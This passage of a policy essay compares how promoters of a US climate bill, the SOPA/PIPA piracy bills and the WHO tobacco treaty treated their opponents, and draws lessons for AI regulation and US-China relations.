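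China's legitimacy as an actor, the merits of its claims and its conduct are separate questions. China is a legitimate actor under international law, with a permanent seat on the Security Council. Its claim to a say in global AI rules is reasonable, since the risks would reach its 1.4 billion people, but its claim to American chips is much more open to dispute. Its conduct has to be judged case by case. Americans who distrust that conduct will often reject the claims as well. Baruch's veto clause had a similar effect, because it would have required the Soviet Union to give up an ordinary right of a permanent Security Council member before it had violated anything.

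The US government has negotiated with China over military AI and incidents, while on chips it has excluded China but monitored it. Promoters of domestic safety laws can't use either approach, but they can design bills that answer the argument about competition with China. Disclosure and testing rules add too little delay to decide a race. For stricter limits, a legislature could make the most burdensome duties take effect only once China adopts comparable ones that outsiders can verify. This would answer the objection that China might not reciprocate, but it would also let China keep those duties from applying to American developers by not adopting its own.

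## Three earlier fights outside AI: a climate bill, two piracy bills and a tobacco treaty

Most fights over AI rules are unfinished, and many of the people who describe them are still taking part. Older fights better test the claim that ignoring opponents makes measures fail, because researchers have had years to collect the votes, polls and documents. A US climate bill passed the House of Representatives in 2009 and failed in the Senate in 2010. Two internet piracy bills collapsed in January 2012 after a mass online protest. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty took effect in 2005, although its promoters had refused to bargain with the tobacco industry.

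The promoters who misjudged their opponents lost and those who studied theirs won, which fits the claim. The details fit it less well, especially in the climate case.

### The bargain behind the climate bill

A cap-and-trade law limits total emissions and issues permits up to that limit, which companies can buy and sell. A company that can cut its emissions cheaply sells its spare permits to one that can't, so the total falls at a lower cost than if every company had to make the same cut. In 1990 Congress used this method against acid rain, with the support of a Republican president, and it worked more cheaply than expected.

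Environmental groups hoped to repeat that success with greenhouse gases. In January 2007 they and the chief executives of large companies announced the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP). According to *Naming the Problem*, by the political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013), USCAP's members each paid $100,000 a year and spent two years negotiating targets, timetables and each industry's share of permits. They published their plan on 15 January 2009, five days before Barack Obama became president.

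The partnership was also meant to win votes. Its members knew that Democrats from coal and oil states would oppose any limit on carbon, so they needed some Republicans. Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013) reports that the members expected the companies to bring in those Republican votes. Republicans had long listened to business, and John McCain, the party's presidential candidate in 2008, had co-sponsored two cap-and-trade bills.

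The environmental groups in USCAP took a greater risk than the companies. A company could help write the bill in USCAP while belonging to a trade association that lobbied against it. The environmental groups had no such alternative, because the partnership would have collapsed if they had campaigned for something stronger. Skocpol thinks this is why they kept making concessions, such as accepting more free permits for polluters.

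In late June 2009 the House passed the bill by 219 votes to 212. Forty-four Democrats voted against it, so it would have failed without the eight Republicans who voted for it. That summer, protesters from the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, confronted Democrats at public meetings. Opponents ran advertisements in which they called the bill "cap and tax" and warned that it could cost a family $3,100 a year. Successive attempts at compromise failed in the Senate. By July 2010 no Republican senator would support any version, and the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up.

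### What the promoters missed

Skocpol argues that USCAP's members bargained with people who no longer controlled Republican votes. She uses the yearly scores that the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, gives members of Congress for their votes. The gap between the average Democratic and Republican scores was 29 points out of 100 in 1990, 63.5 in 2000 and 73.5 in 2010. Republican politicians had moved away from environmental laws long before most Republican voters did.

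The voters began to follow in 2007. Concern about global warming had risen in both parties after Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* and a major United Nations report, but it peaked in mid-2007 and then fell quickly. Scepticism grew most among Republicans. Fox News, which many of them watched, broadcast 39 stories on climate change in 2006 and 190 in 2007. The political scientist Frederick Mayer found that from February 2007 the network's coverage regularly presented climate science as a hoax or a left-wing cause.

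Skocpol concludes that conservative media and think tanks deliberately created much of this doubt. The timing supports her, although a channel can also follow opinions its viewers already hold. Whatever its cause, the doubt mattered to USCAP because a Republican senator who supported a carbon limit now risked losing the next primary. McCain's environmental score had fallen below that of his party's leaders by 2007. In 2010 he faced a primary challenge from a conservative radio host, and by then Tea Party voters and donors had begun to unseat other Republicans they considered too moderate.

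In an interview for WGBH's *Will the grass be greener in Obama's second term* (2013), Skocpol said that this change in the party happened "unbeknownst to the supporters" of the bill. Her report is less consistent about whether they should have noticed. She writes that nothing about their approach looked irrational when Obama took office, but also that the League's own scorecards plainly showed the danger. Both can be true if it was reasonable to hope that a few Republicans would support the bill but unwise to have no other plan.

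Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* agrees with Skocpol about the cause but adds that "lots and lots of people failed to anticipate the Tea Party". This is a fair defence of USCAP's plan as it stood in January 2009, a month before the movement appeared, but a weaker one of overlooking McCain's voting record, which anyone could have checked.

### Rival explanations for the Senate's failure to act

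Some campaigners said afterwards that no such bill could have passed during a deep recession. Skocpol answers that the House passed this one during the downturn, and that Congress passed Obama's health reform, an equally complicated law, in March 2010. The comparison with health reform is imperfect, because people who fear losing their jobs have more reason to want guaranteed insurance and less reason to accept higher energy bills. But concern about warming had also started to fall before the recession began. The recession probably hurt the climate bill's chances but was not decisive.

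Another explanation is the Senate's rules, which in practice require 60 votes for most major bills. Skocpol accepts that this requirement, together with the split between coal-state and other Democrats, made failure unsurprising. Health reform also needed 60 votes, but all 60 members of the Democratic caucus supported it in December 2009. Legal Planet's *The future of climate politics (Pt. 1)* (2013) attributes the two bills' different outcomes partly to the Democrats' lack of unity on climate. The Senate's rules are more a part of Skocpol's explanation than a rival to it, because they made Republican votes necessary and so made misjudging Republicans a serious mistake.

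Leaders of the largest environmental groups blamed Obama for putting health reform first, according to Carbon Tax Center's *Cap and trade post mortems overlook fatal flaw of hide the price* (2013). Skocpol interviewed people from both the health reform and climate campaigns and heard the same complaint about the president in almost the same words, even from the health reform campaigners, who won. The White House had helped find the last votes for the climate bill in the House. When the bill's supporters asked for more help, Obama's chief of staff, Rahm Emanuel, told them "to get me some Republicans". Obama probably could not have persuaded senators who had stopped listening to Fred Krupp, the head of the Environmental Defense Fund, who had worked with Republicans for more than 20 years. The order of the two bills may still have mattered a little, because the Democrats lost their sixtieth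 Senate seat in January 2010, before the Senate had settled on a climate bill.

The Carbon Tax Center, which wants a simple tax on carbon, argues that the bill failed because it hid the price it would put on pollution. In a May 2009 poll, only 24 per cent of Americans said they understood what "cap and trade" meant, so opponents could supply their own frightening figure. The climate writer Bill McKibben doubted that the bill was worth so much regret. In Grist's *Beyond baby steps analyzing the cap and trade flop*, he argued that a policy that can pass Congress is "at best half the battle", because a small price on carbon would come too late to do enough.

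Skocpol's account is strongest on why Republican support disappeared, but it does not show that the bill's promoters could have won if they had seen the change. A similar bill had received 48 votes in the Senate in 2008, and its supporters claimed six more among absent senators. To reach 60, the promoters had to gain Democrats and keep all their Republican votes. Without the Republicans, they would have needed something that coal-state Democrats could defend at home.

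Skocpol's preferred model is the health campaign, which spent $47 million on a network of unions and local groups that kept pressing Democrats to pass the health bill even when it seemed lost. Climate campaigners spent more, but mostly on expert negotiation and on advertisements that rarely mentioned a concrete benefit. A few senators proposed taxing carbon and returning the money to households, which would have given families a reason to care, but by then nobody had built a campaign for the idea. A broader campaign probably could not have saved this bill in 2010, though it might have saved a different climate bill in a later year.

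### Seventeen months of warnings about the piracy bills

In September 2010 two senior senators, Democrat Patrick Leahy and Republican Orrin Hatch, introduced a bill to help the Justice Department shut down websites that distributed pirated films and music. Leahy introduced a successor, the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA), in the Senate in May 2011, and a second successor, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), followed in the House that October. Both bills would have let courts order American internet providers to block foreign piracy sites, and order advertisers and payment companies to stop dealing with those sites.

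Film studios, record companies, the US Chamber of Commerce and leading members of both parties supported the bills. Backers said that piracy cost the economy $58 billion a year. They had reason to be confident, because Congress had usually written copyright law by settling differences between industry lobbies, without involving ordinary users (Benkler, Roberts and colleagues, 2013, *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere*). Benkler and his colleagues mapped the links between 9,757 online stories about the bills to see whose arguments spread.

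Serious objections appeared almost at once. Within ten days of the first bill, 87 internet engineers warned senators that blocking sites could fragment the domain name system, which computers use to find websites by their addresses. The campaign group Demand Progress started a petition that gathered more than 300,000 signatures. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, placed holds on the first bill and on PIPA, so their supporters would need 60 votes to proceed. In June 2011 a group of venture capitalists wrote that PIPA would endanger new companies.

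So the bills' promoters knew they had opponents, but they seem to have thought few people would ever care. In October 2011 Chris Dodd, a former senator who led the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), called the clash between Hollywood and Silicon Valley a "manufactured conflict", according to the Los Angeles Times' *MPAA chief urges Hollywood and Silicon Valley to join forces against piracy* (2011). Someone who believes a conflict is manufactured has little reason to ask what the other side would settle for.

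The largest internet companies had done little to correct him. Benton Foundation's *A Political Coming of Age for the Tech Industry* (2012) described a young and disorganised industry that had "largely steered clear of lobbying". The industry could reach more Americans in a day than any film studio, but it had never used that reach to influence Congress.

### From dormant to definitive

Opposition grew quickly after SOPA appeared. On 15 November 2011, Google, Facebook, Twitter and other companies wrote to the leaders of the two judiciary committees. The next day, campaigners held American Censorship Day, when websites covered their pages and directed visitors to their representatives. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group that had supported SOPA, changed its position the following week.

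In December the House Judiciary Committee published a long list of companies that supported SOPA, to show that the bill was good for business. Opponents used the list to choose targets. One user of the discussion site Reddit proposed a boycott of Go Daddy, a web address registrar on the list, and Go Daddy withdrew its support a day later.

By mid-January the White House had said that it did not support the bills as written, and their chief sponsors had agreed to drop the blocking of domain names, the engineers' main objection. The concession might have satisfied many opponents a year earlier, but it came after Reddit had announced a protest and just as Wikipedia's contributors were deciding to join. In a statement on 17 January, the MPAA (2012) accused technology companies of "resorting to stunts" instead of "coming to the table to find solutions". A few days later, when Dodd asked for a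 summit, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that campaigned against the bills, said that the MPAA had itself turned down an earlier meeting.

On 18 January the English-language Wikipedia shut down for 24 hours in protest, and Reddit and thousands of smaller sites joined it. The Pew Research Center reported at least 4.5 million signatures on a petition that Google organised. The news organisation ProPublica had been recording what each member of Congress said about the bills. The table gives its counts from the morning of the protest and early the next day, as published in *SOPA Opera Update*.

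| Position of members of Congress | Morning of 18 January | Early on 19 January |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 80 | 65 |
| Oppose | 31 | 101 |
| Leaning no | 0 | 41 |
| Unknown or undecided | 429 | 332 |

Most of the change came from people who had taken no public position, though at least six co-sponsors also withdrew that day. ProPublica created the "leaning no" category only during the protest, so a few of those 41 may already have had doubts. It found nobody who announced support that day.

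By the evening of 19 January, opponents led by 100 to 26 in the House, while supporters still led by 37 to 22 in the Senate, according to Neowin's *SOPA opposition in Congress grows to 122 members*. But Reid needed 60 votes and was losing supporters, so he postponed the Senate vote the next day, as the Los Angeles Times' *MPAA's Dodd warns Washington not to let pirates sink PIPA/SOPA* (2012) reported.

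The next table codes the opponents as the bills' sponsors and lobbyists probably saw them.

| Opponent | September 2010 | 18 January 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet companies | Dormant: money and huge audiences, no standing in copyright talks | Definitive |
| Ordinary users | Dormant: votes, but no part in copyright law and no knowledge of the bill | Definitive |
| Engineers, law professors and campaigners | Dependent: expertise and alarm, little power | Definitive, through the companies and users |

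The blackout came only nine weeks after American Censorship Day. A Senate vote scheduled for late January gave the opposition urgency. Its legitimacy came partly from the experts and partly from the way people protested, since a legislator can dismiss a rival industry's lobbyist more easily than thousands of constituents who call. Google's audience and the engineers' arguments were much more effective together than either had been alone.

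Benkler and his colleagues think that a loose network of campaigners, technology journalists and individuals changed the debate, and that Google and Facebook joined late. Some commentators thought instead that the two companies had simply become the newest powerful lobbies in Washington. The maps made by Benkler's team support their account of the public argument, but leave out private meetings, emails and most social media, so they could not have shown a decisive lobbying campaign. The speed of the change is better evidence for the team's view. At least 70 members of Congress declared their opposition in one day.

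Of these three cases, the piracy bills best support the claim that ignoring opponents causes failure. They faced no recession or party split, and on the morning of the protest they had far more declared supporters than opponents. Dodd later compared the opposition to a "tsunami" that had moved below the radar, in the Broadcasting & Cable profile *Chris Dodd Takes His Battle to the People*. *Dodd Calls for Hollywood and Silicon Valley to Meet* (Cieply and Wyatt, 2012) explains that the law barred him, as a former senator, from lobbying Congress until 2013, so he could not hear members' doubts in person. By April he had concluded that anti-piracy legislation was dead at least until after that year's elections, and in a speech he asked Silicon Valley to cooperate (Silva, 2012, *Hollywood, Silicon Valley need unity, leader says*).

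Benkler and his colleagues warn against expecting the same thing elsewhere. The bills threatened the websites people used to organise against them, and stopping a bill in Congress is much easier than passing one.

### A treaty against an industry

The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control commits governments to measures such as higher tobacco taxes, advertising bans, smoke-free public places and large health warnings. Negotiations began in October 2000, governments adopted the treaty in May 2003, and more than 180 have since joined.

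The tobacco treaty's promoters knew their opponent unusually well because lawsuits in the United States had forced tobacco companies in the 1990s to release millions of pages of internal memos, budgets and plans. The WHO asked a committee of experts, chaired by the Swiss health official Thomas Zeltner, to search these documents for evidence about the organisation itself. The committee reported in July 2000 that the companies had worked for years to undermine the WHO's work on tobacco. It found that they had secretly paid seemingly independent scientists and consultants, tried to turn other UN agencies against the WHO, and used an association of tobacco growers to present their own objections as those of farmers in poor countries.

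Officials usually learn what an opponent wants and fears by negotiating with it, but health officials could learn much of this from the documents. They could see which arguments the companies believed and which they made only for effect. They could also prepare for particular tactics, for example by asking who had paid a scientist or a farmers' group before giving weight to their views.

The tobacco companies testified at public hearings that the WHO held in October 2000, just before the treaty talks began. Their best argument was that fair procedure required consulting them. Tobacco is a lawful product that adults choose to buy, public bodies normally consult the businesses they regulate, and companies know things about manufacturing and smuggling that a health ministry does not. The evidence of secret payments weakened this argument considerably, because public bodies need to know who is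 behind the views they hear.

Article 5.3 of the treaty made refusing to bargain a legal duty. It requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry", though only in accordance with national law. According to *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone?* (Ralston, Bialous and Collin, 2022), no other treaty of this kind explicitly aims to manage the risks from a named industry with opposing interests.

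In 2008 the member governments adopted guidelines that describe the conflict between the tobacco industry and public health as irreconcilable. Under the guidelines, officials should meet companies only when strictly necessary to regulate them, and then openly. They should refuse partnerships and voluntary agreements, avoid conflicts of interest, require companies to disclose their activities, and treat a state-owned tobacco company like any other. These rules allow some contact but give companies no part in deciding policy.

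The tobacco industry had great power and an urgent claim, but it lost most of its legitimacy because of the documents. This made it a "dangerous" stakeholder in the narrow sense used in salience theory. Selling cigarettes remained legal, so it fell into that class because of its conduct rather than its existence. It was "excluded but watched", which is close to the 1997 advice to identify such actors without acknowledging them.

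### Did exclusion work?

Countries agreed on the treaty with the tobacco industry excluded, which is the clearest evidence in favour of exclusion. But the industry could still reach the talks through friendly governments. The United States signed the treaty in 2004 and has never ratified it. In China, one state body both regulates tobacco and sells most of the country's cigarettes, so a rule separating the industry from the government makes little sense there.

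The results since then are mixed. *Impact of the WHO FCTC over the first decade* found that the treaty had generally helped tobacco control, but that no country had fully applied Article 5.3 and that industry interference was still the largest barrier. *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making?* reports that by 2014, 61 per cent of the governments that reported to the WHO had complete smoking bans, and only half required picture warnings. Companies also challenged plain packaging in Australia and larger warnings in Uruguay under trade and investment agreements. Both governments won after years of expensive litigation.

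Bialous (2019), in *Impact of implementation of the WHO FCTC on the tobacco industry's behaviour*, likewise concluded that the treaty and its guidelines had not completely stopped the industry's interference. No rule completely stops what it forbids, so a fairer test would compare governments that limit contact with the industry with those that do not.

Assunta and Dorotheo (2015), in *SEATCA Tobacco Industry Interference Index*, asked correspondents in seven South-East Asian countries to score their governments against the tobacco treaty's guidelines. Where officials had more unnecessary contact with the industry, the industry also had more influence on policy. Brunei had the least interference. Indonesia, which has a large tobacco industry and never joined the treaty, had the most. Supporters of excluding the industry would expect this pattern, but seven countries is a very small sample,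 and the same correspondents scored both contact and influence. Cause could also run the other way, because a government that already favours its tobacco companies will meet them more often.

The rule has been much easier to adopt than to follow. Bhojani, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing the World Health Organization*, studied 17 Indian states with their own policies under Article 5.3 and found that implementation was still far from what the treaty intended. Ralston and colleagues describe a similar paradox worldwide, in which health experts agree that the article is important but doubt its progress. Excluding the industry was compatible with a successful treaty and may have strengthened it, but nobody knows how well full exclusion works, because no government has tried it.

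### Failing to see an opponent and refusing to accommodate one

| Fight | Opponent | Treatment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate bill | Large companies | Bargained with | Some supported the bill |
| Climate bill | Republican senators | Underrated | None supported it by July 2010 |
| Climate bill | Conservative voters and media | Overlooked | Made support too risky for Republicans |
| Piracy bills | Internet companies and experts | Underrated, then offered a late concession | Joined the protest |
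| Piracy bills | Internet users | Overlooked | Persuaded Congress to shelve both bills |
| Tobacco treaty | Tobacco industry | Excluded but watched | Could not stop the treaty, but slowed its use |

The climate bill's promoters bargained far more than the tobacco treaty's did, but they lost. They gave large companies valuable concessions, but those companies could not protect a Republican senator from angry primary voters. The promoters had overlooked the opponents who decided the result, and Senator Ted Cruz made a similar mistake with Marsha Blackburn over the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws.

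Health officials, by contrast, rejected the tobacco industry's claims after studying them. It also helped that they were writing a treaty, because a hostile government could stay out without stopping the others, whereas 41 senators could block a climate bill for the whole country. The tobacco treaty might therefore have survived some misjudgements that would have defeated a bill in the Senate. Scientists had also been gathering evidence against smoking for half a century, so the companies had few defenders outside the places that grew or made tobacco.

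Refusing to negotiate with an opponent requires knowing more about it than bargaining does. In a negotiation, the other side has to reveal at least some of what it wants, and a promoter who has misjudged its strength may find out in time to change the offer. A promoter who refuses to negotiate has to learn about the opponent in some other way. The WHO had the tobacco companies' own files. The promoters of the climate and piracy bills had no such files, but they could have used voting records, primary campaigns, petitions and engineers' letters, all of which were public before the decisive votes.

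Refusal also makes more sense when no agreement could satisfy both sides. The treaty's purpose was to reduce smoking, so tobacco companies would lose customers under any version that worked. Film studios and internet companies had much more room for agreement. In December 2011 Wyden and Representative Darrell Issa, a California Republican, introduced an alternative bill that would have cut off payments and advertising to foreign piracy sites without blocking them. Several technology companies supported it. The studios rejected it as too weak, and the bills they preferred failed a month later.
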